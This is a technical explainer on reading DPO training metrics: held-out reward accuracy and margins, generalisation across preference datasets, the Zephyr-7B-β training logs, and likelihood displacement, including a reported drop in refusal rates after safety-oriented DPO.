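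If accuracy at a margin of 4 is only 80%, the policy is overconfident. One way to measure this is to multiply every held-out margin by the same positive factor and find the factor that gives the lowest loss. In the earlier example of a policy that responds only to thoroughness, with margins of 4 in size and an accuracy of 80%, the best factor is 0.35, which lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.50. If this rescaled loss falls between checkpoints, the policy has become better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. If it stays flat while the mean margin rises, the margins have probably only grown in scale.

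### Held-out pairs from another source

Held-out pairs from the training dataset share its quirks, such as the style of the models that wrote the answers, the labellers' habits and any tendency for longer answers to win. A policy that learns these quirks will also improve on the held-out pairs. A second held-out set from another source can help detect this. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, measures reward accuracy on UltraFeedback and on two datasets absent from training, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2.

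Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls between sources. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three datasets, once with DPO and once as a separate reward model, with three seeds each. They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies were:

| Training data | DPO, same dataset | Reward model, same dataset | DPO, other datasets | Reward model, other datasets |
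|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Average | 76.7% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The study reports that DPO's implicit reward suffers a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% under distribution shift, measured relative to the separate reward model. Both methods lose much more accuracy between the dataset they were trained on and other datasets, about 13 points for DPO and 10 for the reward model. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because labellers in different datasets have different preferences. In the most extreme case, a Gemma-2B policy trained on Chatbot Arena scored 72.9% on Arena pairs and 52.4% on HH-RLHF, barely better than guessing.

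The reward model beat DPO in 52% of the comparisons on the training dataset and over 90% of those on other datasets. The exceptions included Gemma-2B trained on Arena, where DPO did about one point better on UltraFeedback and Nectar.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its reliance on particular words. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one word at a given point lowers the probability of the alternatives, so training on a chosen answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

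They showed this with prompts that asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers agreed and the rejected answers disagreed, with four fixed wordings for each side. The reward model and the implicit reward both reached 100% accuracy on these wordings, even with new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward model stayed at 100% but the implicit reward fell to about 2%, far below chance. A standard held-out split would have missed the problem because it would have paired new prompts with the same wordings.

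The effect is weaker on real data, and it doesn't always favour the reward model. These are the averages over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same prompts, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
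| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another math dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better on math and code after training on UltraFeedback, so it isn't worse under every kind of shift. On UltraFeedback's own held-out pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, while Lin and colleagues, using different models and training settings, found a gap of less than 2. For someone reading margins, the most worrying result is the implicit reward's fall from 97.2% on held-out RewardMATH pairs to 51.5% on another set of math problems.

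A common alternative explanation is that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also be able to write good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, although the model could not generate a single valid route. The model evidently didn't need to learn to generate valid routes in order to rank them above invalid ones.

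*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, scored the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO at 55.4% and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 70.0%. The two had different training data, so this is weaker evidence about the form of the reward than the controlled studies.

These results suggest adding pairs from another dataset to the held-out set, along with a copy of the original held-out pairs with both answers paraphrased. Accuracy on either addition is normally lower than on the original held-out pairs. If accuracy keeps rising on the original held-out pairs but stalls or falls on the other two groups, the policy is probably learning the wording or quirks of its dataset.

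### How training data limits accuracy on another source

A model can only learn about differences that its training pairs contain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) formalizes this as a bound on test accuracy for models that learn scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. The bound depends on margin, which here means the difference between two answers' true scores, and on a quantity called connectivity.

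Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter on the test data. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the model could learn, and calculate

(mean squared difference between their margins on training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test answers to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is near zero, two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test answers, and the training data can't show which is right. Similarly, if a sports league's northern and southern teams never play each other, no number of matches within each half can show which half is stronger.

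With high probability, and if the model is capable of representing the true scores, the bound for any threshold k is

test accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Large margins leave room for error in the learned scores, and high connectivity keeps that error small.

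To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and answers, with new labels from a strong reward model. The results are averages over five seeds:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
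| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Ranking these datasets by margin alone would put SHP last, but it beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on the UltraFeedback test. Connectivity may explain this. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while the test covers general instructions. UltraFeedback still does best, with less connectivity than SHP but a much larger margin.

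Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern with two variables. PKU-SafeRLHF is lower than HH-RLHF on both variables but has slightly higher accuracy, though the difference is within the noise. The margins in the table are also learned, because nobody knows the true scores of real answers. In separate experiments on synthetic data, where the true scores were known, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy was not always good when connectivity was high.

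The study's reward models were also much simpler than a DPO policy. Each was a single linear layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it gave similar scores to answers with similar internal representations. DPO's implicit reward can move in opposite directions for an answer and its paraphrase, so a DPO policy may still have poor accuracy on new wordings even if its training dataset looks well connected by this measure.

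## Reading the two curves together in a documented run

A rising training margin can accompany very different results on held-out pairs. This table gives an initial interpretation of each combination, assuming the training and held-out pairs come from the same source and the same script scores them.

| Held-out accuracy | Held-out margin | Validation loss | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Improvement that extends to new pairs |
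| Flat | Rises | Rises | More confidence, no better discrimination |
| Flat | Flat | Flat or rising slowly | Memorization of the training pairs |
| Falls | Rises or falls | Usually rises | Harm |
| Near 100% | Large | Near zero | Leakage, or a surface cue that gives away the label |

Improvement is plausible when all three held-out measures get better, but the policy may only have learned a pattern in the dataset, such as longer answers being preferred. Splitting the held-out pairs by which answer is longer tests for this. If accuracy rises where the chosen answer is longer and falls where it is shorter, the policy has mostly learned to favour length. It is much safer to conclude that the policy has improved if the gain also appears on pairs from another source and in the answers the policy generates.

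When accuracy stays flat while the margin and the loss both rise, the policy is usually enlarging margins it already had, including those on pairs it ranks incorrectly. The rescaled loss from the previous section is a way to check this, and it may show an improvement that accuracy is too coarse to measure. A small held-out set can also hide a real gain in accuracy, since a few dozen pairs are too few to detect an improvement of three percentage points.

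Flat held-out accuracy and margin suggest memorization only if the policy has already trained on the pairs used to compute the training margin. In a first-epoch log, it generally hasn't. If the training margin rises during that epoch and the held-out margin doesn't, the more likely cause is a difference between the two sets, such as their source, prompt format or degree of truncation. A training probe can confirm memorization.

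A fall in accuracy calls for a paired test and then a look at the pairs whose margins changed sign. If most of them belong to one category, such as requests the model should refuse, the policy may have become worse on that category and better on others. The held-out labellers may also have had different preferences from the training labellers, in which case the policy is following its training data correctly. If accuracy is far below 50%, it's worth checking whether someone swapped the chosen and rejected columns in one of the files.

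Held-out accuracy near 100% is suspicious with human labels because people disagree. If 80% of raters agree on each pair and the dataset records one vote, a policy that always picks the majority answer still scores only 80%. Labels based on a checkable answer allow higher scores, but the policy may still rely on surface cues, as the poor transfer between math datasets in the study by Razin and colleagues suggests. Besides searching for duplicates, you can score each pair of answers with a prompt from another pair. If accuracy hardly drops, the policy is probably responding to the style or format of the answers rather than how well they fit the prompt.

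### Three epochs of Zephyr-7B-β

The log of Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, shows several of these patterns in one run. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* lists 58 evaluations, one every 100 steps, with 32 training pairs per step. According to *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations for one epoch, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback for three epochs with β = 0.1.

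UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, partly to make the task harder. Some pairs probably contain two answers with almost the same score, which limits the accuracy any policy could reach.

These are seven of the 58 rows:

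| Step | Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.610 | 73.4% | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.554 | 0.496 | 79.7% | 1.51 |
| 1,900 | 0.98 | 0.497 | 0.529 | 82.8% | 1.42 |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 0.092 | 0.537 | 78.1% | 2.02 |
| 3,800 | 1.96 | 0.135 | 0.602 | 82.8% | 2.38 |
| 3,900 | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.612 | 82.8% | 2.59 |
| 5,800 | 2.99 | 0.005 | 0.752 | 78.1% | 3.79 |

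The reward columns in the card's original table are evaluation figures, even though TRL also uses their names for training metrics. Only the training loss describes training pairs. The last row nearly matches the results that the card lists separately for the evaluation set. The margins also can't come from the same pairs as the training loss, because a mean margin of 3.79 requires an average loss of at least 0.022, four times the 0.005 in that row.

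The first 400 steps look like real improvement. The policy had trained on 12,800 pairs by then, about a fifth of the dataset, and all three held-out measures had got better. Validation loss was 0.496, the lowest of the run.

For the rest of the first epoch, the validation loss moved between 0.50 and 0.60 without a clear trend, and the held-out margin stayed between 1.1 and 1.65. The loss jumped from 0.503 to 0.596 between steps 500 and 600. Each evaluation uses the same held-out pairs, so this jump came from changes in the policy and not from a new sample. The exact position of the minimum means little when the loss moves this much, but the loss never returned to its step-400 level, and it climbed through the second and third epochs.

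### The drop in training loss between epochs

The training loss fell from 0.497 to 0.092 between steps 1,900 and 2,000, and from 0.135 to 0.022 between steps 3,800 and 3,900. An epoch took about 1,940 steps in this run, so each drop came at the start of a new pass through the data. Averaging the card's rows by epoch makes the staircase clearer:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out margin |
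|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.540 | 77.0% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.577 | 81.8% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.717 | 81.0% | 3.54 |

The training and validation losses were about the same in the first epoch, when every training pair was still new to the policy, and they separated once the pairs began to repeat.

The drops are too fast to come from learning in the new epoch. Step 3,900 is only about 20 steps into the third epoch, and few of the pairs in those steps had already come up in that epoch, so the policy had learned what it knew about them in earlier passes. Each printed training loss must also cover only a short stretch of training. An average over the previous 100 steps would have included about 80 steps from the second epoch, when the loss was around 0.10, and could not have been as low as 0.022. Averages over so few batches are noisy, which may be why the printed training loss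 was 0.691 at step 1,400 and 0.466 at step 1,500.

The clearest sign of memorization in the log is the gap at step 2,000 between 0.092 on training pairs and 0.537 on held-out pairs. Both sets come from UltraFeedback, so they differ mainly in that the policy had trained on one of them. One pass over about 62,000 pairs was enough to produce this gap.

This means that by step 1,900 of the first epoch, the policy was fitting the pairs it had trained on far better than new ones, which is the memorization pattern in the first table. Every column had looked roughly flat since step 400, as if the policy had stopped learning. A training probe would have shown the memorization before the second epoch began.

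The held-out margin also jumped at the boundaries, from 1.42 to 2.02 at the first and from 2.38 to 3.03 at the second, between steps 3,800 and 4,000. So repeating the training pairs also widened the margins on pairs the policy had never trained on, but accuracy fell at the first boundary and stayed the same at the second.

### How large the training margin became

The card has no training margin, but the training loss sets a lower limit on it. Because the DPO loss is convex, an average loss of L is possible only if

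mean margin ≥ −log(e^L − 1)

Applied to the printed training losses, this gives:

| Step | Training loss | Lowest possible mean training margin | Held-out margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.497 | 0.4 | 1.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.092 | 2.3 | 2.02 |
| 3,900 | 0.022 | 3.8 | 2.59 |
| 5,800 | 0.005 | 5.2 | 3.79 |

The last row uses the card's unrounded loss, 0.0054. By then, training had widened the log-probability gap by at least 52 nats on average for the training pairs that loss covers, compared with 38 nats for the held-out pairs. One printed loss covers few batches, so the average of the last ten, 0.0094, is a steadier basis. It puts the lower limit on the average training reward margin at 4.7.

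The actual training margin was probably well above either figure. The formula gives the exact mean only if all pairs have the same margin, and otherwise underestimates it. At step 1,900, for example, it gives 0.36 for the held-out pairs, although their logged margin was 1.42.

The second and third epochs fit the pattern of growing confidence. From step 2,000 to step 5,800, the held-out margin rose from 2.02 to 3.79 and the validation loss rose from 0.537 to 0.752, while accuracy began and ended at 78.1%. Validation loss first exceeded its value before training, ln 2 (0.693), at step 4,200 and stayed above it from step 4,500 onwards. It ended that high despite the 78% accuracy because confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

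The held-out margin almost levelled off, rising only from 3.70 to 3.79 over the last 700 steps. This doesn't show that the policy had reached its best margin, because the learning rate was by then too low for the policy to change much. The rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell linearly to zero, and by step 5,100 it was below 14% of its peak.

### Why the accuracy may rest on 64 pairs

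All 58 accuracies on the card are multiples of 1/64, to within rounding. For example, 82.8% is 53/64 and 78.1% is 50/64. If evaluation had averaged over a thousand pairs, most of the values would have fallen between these multiples. Each accuracy therefore probably covers only 64 pairs, although the card doesn't give the number.

The held-out set may have been that small, but the card more likely shows the results from just one of 16 GPUs. Each GPU scored four pairs at a time, so 16 batches would make 64 pairs on one GPU and about 1,000 across all 16.

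The QLoRA run discussed below fits the same explanation. Its accuracies are multiples of 1/256, and it used eight GPUs that each scored eight pairs at a time. If each GPU processed 32 batches, it scored 256 pairs, and the whole set had about 2,000. Held-out sets of 1,000 and 2,000 pairs are more natural choices for a dataset this large than sets of 64 and 256.

Early code for DPO training also supports this. Intel published an adapted version of TRL's DPO trainer in which only the main process (the copy of the program that coordinates the others) stores the reward metrics, and the trainer then averages them over batches. Intel's version has no evaluation step of its own, so it doesn't show how TRL handled evaluation in 2023. An early version of Hugging Face's TRL documentation defines reward accuracy as a mean but doesn't specify which GPUs it covers.

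The loss columns probably cover more pairs. TRL's trainer builds on Transformers, another Hugging Face library. A change to Transformers, *Make sure shown loss in distributed training is correctly averaged*, averages the displayed training loss over all processes. If the validation loss also covers every GPU, the loss and the accuracy in the same row of the card come from samples of different sizes. Comparing columns in a log from several GPUs therefore requires knowing which pairs each column covers.

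With 64 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 95% interval around the final 78.1% runs from 68% to 88%. Even at the lower end, the policy ranks most pairs correctly, which still contrasts with a validation loss above ln 2. The sample is too small to support conclusions from smaller differences, such as the fall from 82.8% to 78.1% at the first epoch boundary, which is a net change of three pairs. The highest accuracy in the log, 87.5% at steps 3,200 and 4,800, is six pairs above the final one and is the largest of 58 noisy values.

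Averaging by epoch doesn't solve the problem. Average accuracy rose from 77.0% in the first epoch to 81.8% in the second, a difference of about three pairs. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints, but if each evaluation used the same 64 pairs, averaging 19 evaluations doesn't enlarge the sample. Discrimination may therefore have improved by several points in the second epoch, or not at all. "Flat" is the best short description of the accuracy column, but the evidence for it is weak.

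### Better benchmark scores after overfitting

Tunstall and colleagues noticed the overfitting during training, when the policy reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch of DPO. To see whether this harmed the model, they varied the number of epochs of supervised fine-tuning and of DPO and compared the resulting models on chat benchmarks. The strongest had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO.

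They used two benchmarks. In MT-Bench, the model answers a question and a follow-up question, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, the model answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to produce a win rate.

| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one epoch | 6.64 | 85.7% (1.2) |
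| The same, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% (1.2) |
| The same, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% (1.0) |

The first epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.4 points, well within the noise. The three-epoch model did 4.5 points better than the one-epoch model, which is 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. On MT-Bench, about half of the total gain came with the additional epochs. Validation loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.75 during those epochs in the three-epoch run. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have chosen step 400 and might have missed most of the improvement.

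The comparison with rejected answers seems to matter for the extra gain, which did not come simply from imitating UltraFeedback's good answers. As an alternative to DPO, Tunstall and colleagues tried one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scored answers alone. They say this had no impact, but their table shows scores falling from 85.7% to 78.5% on AlpacaEval and from 6.64 to 6.19 on MT-Bench.

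The results are weaker evidence about stopping a run early, because a one-epoch model differs from the three-epoch run stopped after one epoch. The learning rate falls to zero by the end of a one-epoch run, but in the three-epoch run it was still at about three quarters of its peak at that point. The benchmarks therefore compare runs of different planned lengths and don't show how the policy at step 400 or step 1,900 would have scored.

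GPT-4 also scored the answers that became the training pairs and judged both benchmarks. A policy that learned more of GPT-4's preferences in the later epochs would get higher scores even where those preferences differ from people's. Tunstall and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their study, noting that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own outputs, as well as long answers that may be wrong. But they also cite earlier work in which scores on these benchmarks correlated closely with human ratings, so the gain may be partly or even mostly real.

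This result also depended on the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. When that lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered the benchmark scores, so the same number of DPO epochs could help one starting model and harm another. For Zephyr-7B-β, the rising validation loss correctly showed that the policy was overconfident about held-out pairs, but it was a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

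### A one-epoch run from the same team

The log of zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora is a useful comparison because the same team trained this model, also on UltraFeedback. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing a compressed copy of the model and training a small set of added weights. The run lasted one epoch, with β = 0.01, 64 pairs per step and a peak learning rate ten times Zephyr-7B-β's.

| Step | Training loss | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out margin |
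|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 69.9% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 72.7% | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.564 | 0.548 | 74.2% | 0.66 |

This run fits the improvement pattern because accuracy and margin rise while validation loss never increases between evaluations. The evidence on accuracy is modest. If each accuracy value covers 256 pairs, the model ranks 11 more pairs correctly at step 900 than at step 100. That gain would be 3.3 standard deviations from zero if the model corrected 11 pairs and made no new errors, but only 1.3 if it corrected 40 and made 29 new errors. Validation loss falls more steadily and is probably measured on more pairs.

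The two runs used different values of β, so their margins need to be compared in nats. The QLoRA run moved the held-out gap by 66 nats and the full Zephyr-7B-β run by 38. At the end of its first epoch, Zephyr-7B-β had moved the gap by about 14 nats. The QLoRA run's lower β and higher learning rate should both let its policy move further, but the logs don't show how much each contributed. Tunstall and colleagues expected QLoRA-like methods to give results similar to full training, but the two runs differ in too many settings to test that. The QLoRA card also has no chat benchmark scores to compare with the 90.6%.

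The matching losses aren't enough to show that the QLoRA policy generalized while Zephyr-7B-β overfitted, because the training and validation losses of Zephyr-7B-β also matched throughout its first epoch. If its developers had stopped at step 1,900, the log would have ended before the drop to 0.092 and looked healthy. The QLoRA run ended before any pair was repeated, so we can't use its log to rule out the same kind of memorization. Hugging Face has published the final QLoRA weights and the dataset, so anyone could check by scoring a few hundred training pairs with the finished model and comparing their margins with those of the held-out pairs.

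## When the margin grows because both answers become less likely

A reward margin is a difference, so a run can reach the same margin through very different changes to the two answers. With β = 0.1, here are three ways to reach a margin of 2.0:

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Change in chosen answer (nats) | Change in rejected answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | -0.5 | +15 | -5 |
| 0 | -2 | 0 | -20 |
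| -3 | -5 | -30 | -50 |

The loss is 0.127 in every row. In the first row, the chosen answer has become more likely. In the second, only the rejected answer has become less likely, and the probability it lost has gone to answers other than the chosen one. In the third, both answers have become less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, the probability these two lost has gone to other answers, most of which no labeller has seen. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect, where the loss improves while the chosen answers become less likely, likelihood displacement.

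A fall in a long answer's log-probability matters even when its probability is already almost zero, as it is at -250 nats, because changing the token probabilities at one position affects many possible answers. In a 300-token answer, a fall of 30 nats averages 0.1 nats per token, so a typical token loses about 10% of its probability to alternatives. In a 10-token answer, the same fall averages 3 nats per token, which leaves a typical token with 5% of its former probability.

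Displacement also occurs in runs that look healthy. In the zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora log, the rejected reward fell by 1.54 between steps 100 and 900, while the margin rose by only 0.63. The chosen reward must have fallen too, by about 0.9. At that run's β of 0.01, this is a drop of about 90 nats in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

### Why the loss allows it

If both answers' log-probabilities fall by the same amount, the margin doesn't change. The third row of the table is the first row with both log-probabilities 45 nats lower. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, you can scale down the probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a prompt by the same factor and give the freed probability to any answers outside the dataset. The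 new policy also minimizes the loss, even if those other answers are gibberish.

Some displacement is correct, because the RLHF solution behind DPO rescales the probabilities of all answers. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a reward of 1.0 and the other half have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the rescaling subtracts 0.93 from every reward. A rare chosen answer with a reward of 0.8 then has an implicit reward of -0.13, so its log-probability should fall by 1.3 nats even though it beat a worse answer, because the model already gives better answers half the time.

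*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring reason why both answers can become less likely. The DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalizes drift from the reference model only on answers in the dataset. Under that objective, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal policy gives every dataset answer at most 1/e of its reference probability. At β = 0.1, the chosen reward is then -0.1 or lower.

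### How one answer pulls the other down

These results show which policies the loss permits, but not why training moves towards them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the movement through what they call gradient entanglement. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_r the gradient of the rejected answer's. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, and for a small step the effects are approximately

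change in log π(chosen) = C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in log π(rejected) = C × (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β × σ(−m). The inner product g_c·g_r is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both lines because any step that lowers the rejected answer also lowers whatever the chosen answer has in common with it. There are three possible outcomes:

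| Inner product g_c·g_r | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g_c‖² and ‖g_r‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g_c‖² but below ‖g_r‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖g_r‖² but below ‖g_c‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The margin grows in all three cases, because the first change minus the second is C × ‖g_c − g_r‖², which can't be negative. Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7. The inner product is 1.4, so the log-probability of the chosen answer changes by -0.4C and that of the rejected answer by -2.6C. If the gradients had been the same length, the chosen answer's log-probability could not have fallen. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the longer gradient, which makes a fall in both log-probabilities the more common failure, but both can also rise. When they tuned two models on TL;DR,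 a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the held-out log-probabilities of both answers tended to rise for Mistral 7B and fall for Llama-3 8B.

Overlapping gradients are common in preference data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3-8B model that had not yet had preference tuning and found that the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. For 81.7% of pairs, it was smaller than ‖g_r‖², so a step on the pair alone would make the rejected answer less likely. By the formulas above, a step on most of the other 18.3% would make both answers more likely. After DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen answers had fallen on test pairs too, so displacement isn't limited to the pairs used in training.

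Shared wording is one source of overlap. Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected answer differs only in starting with "Negative". The two labels are alternatives for the first word, so training raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative". At the next word, training raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The network processes these two contexts similarly, so the updates mostly cancel. The downward update is larger if the model gave the word a lower probability in the rejected answer, because less likely tokens have larger gradients. The same happens at every later shared word, while identical words before the first difference have no effect.

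Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on pairs like these. The chosen answer became more likely only when the answers were a single word, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. But in the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients did not satisfy the condition for a fall. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The condition is therefore better for understanding why displacement happens than for predicting when it will.

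Training on other pairs can also make a chosen answer less likely. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs.

### Similar answers and lost refusals

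Displacement can happen even when a model trains on a single pair of one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of answering "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" became more likely.

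A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Training on this pair moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes". Yuan and colleagues proved that with single-token answers, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but their proof assumes that training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal state fixed.

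Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained probability, so the meaning of the answer stayed the same. The chosen reward would be strongly negative whether the displacement was benign or catastrophic.

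To find the pairs responsible, they propose the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. A hidden embedding is the model's internal representation at one position in the text. With S_c for the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer and S_r for the sum over the rejected answer,

CHES = S_c·S_r − ‖S_c‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. Computing CHES takes one pass over the data and no training. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took five groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. The likelihood of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, didn't predict the falls, so shared wording is only part of the explanation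 on real data. Length also contributes, since the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs.

The safety experiment in the same study shows the effect catastrophic displacement can have. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They generated two answers per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the better one.

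| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. The loss went down as intended, but probability shifted from the chosen refusals to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that keeps the chosen answers likely also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than training on the selected pairs did.

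### Whether the fall reverses

More training may not restore the probability of the chosen answers. Pipano and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 TL;DR pairs for four epochs. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. Under their modified loss, SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. SquaredPO multiplies β for each answer by the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's. If an answer's log-probability is 2 nats below the reference model's, β is 7.4 times as large, so a further fall has a much greater effect on the loss.

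The decline was much less persistent in the second setting, where Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback. Of the answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 93.72% did so again in the second, but only 35.57% kept declining through the fourth (1.64% with SquaredPO). These percentages also don't show how many answers became less likely in the first epoch.

In the Llama run, GPT-4 compared each tuned model's summaries with those of the starting model. The win rates were:

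| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO's decline is what we would expect if displacement were harmful, but the two losses differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that displacement caused the decline. After one epoch of DPO, many chosen answers had already lost a lot of probability, but the model was still doing as well as its SquaredPO counterpart here and on two chat benchmarks. Zephyr-7B-β's benchmark scores were higher after three epochs than after one, although its chosen reward ended negative.

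### The sign of the chosen reward as a guide to checkpoints

The strongest claim for watching the chosen reward comes from Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent that looks up and changes records with software tools. The 161 preference pairs came from the agent's own attempts, with an action from a successful attempt as the chosen answer and one from a failed attempt as the rejected answer. Tang tried 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 tasks, and reports training metrics for three of them:

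| Steps | β | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 150 | 0.20 | -0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.15 | -1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

Someone who selected by largest margin or highest accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. Tang concludes that the most useful signal across all 16 configurations was whether the chosen reward was positive.

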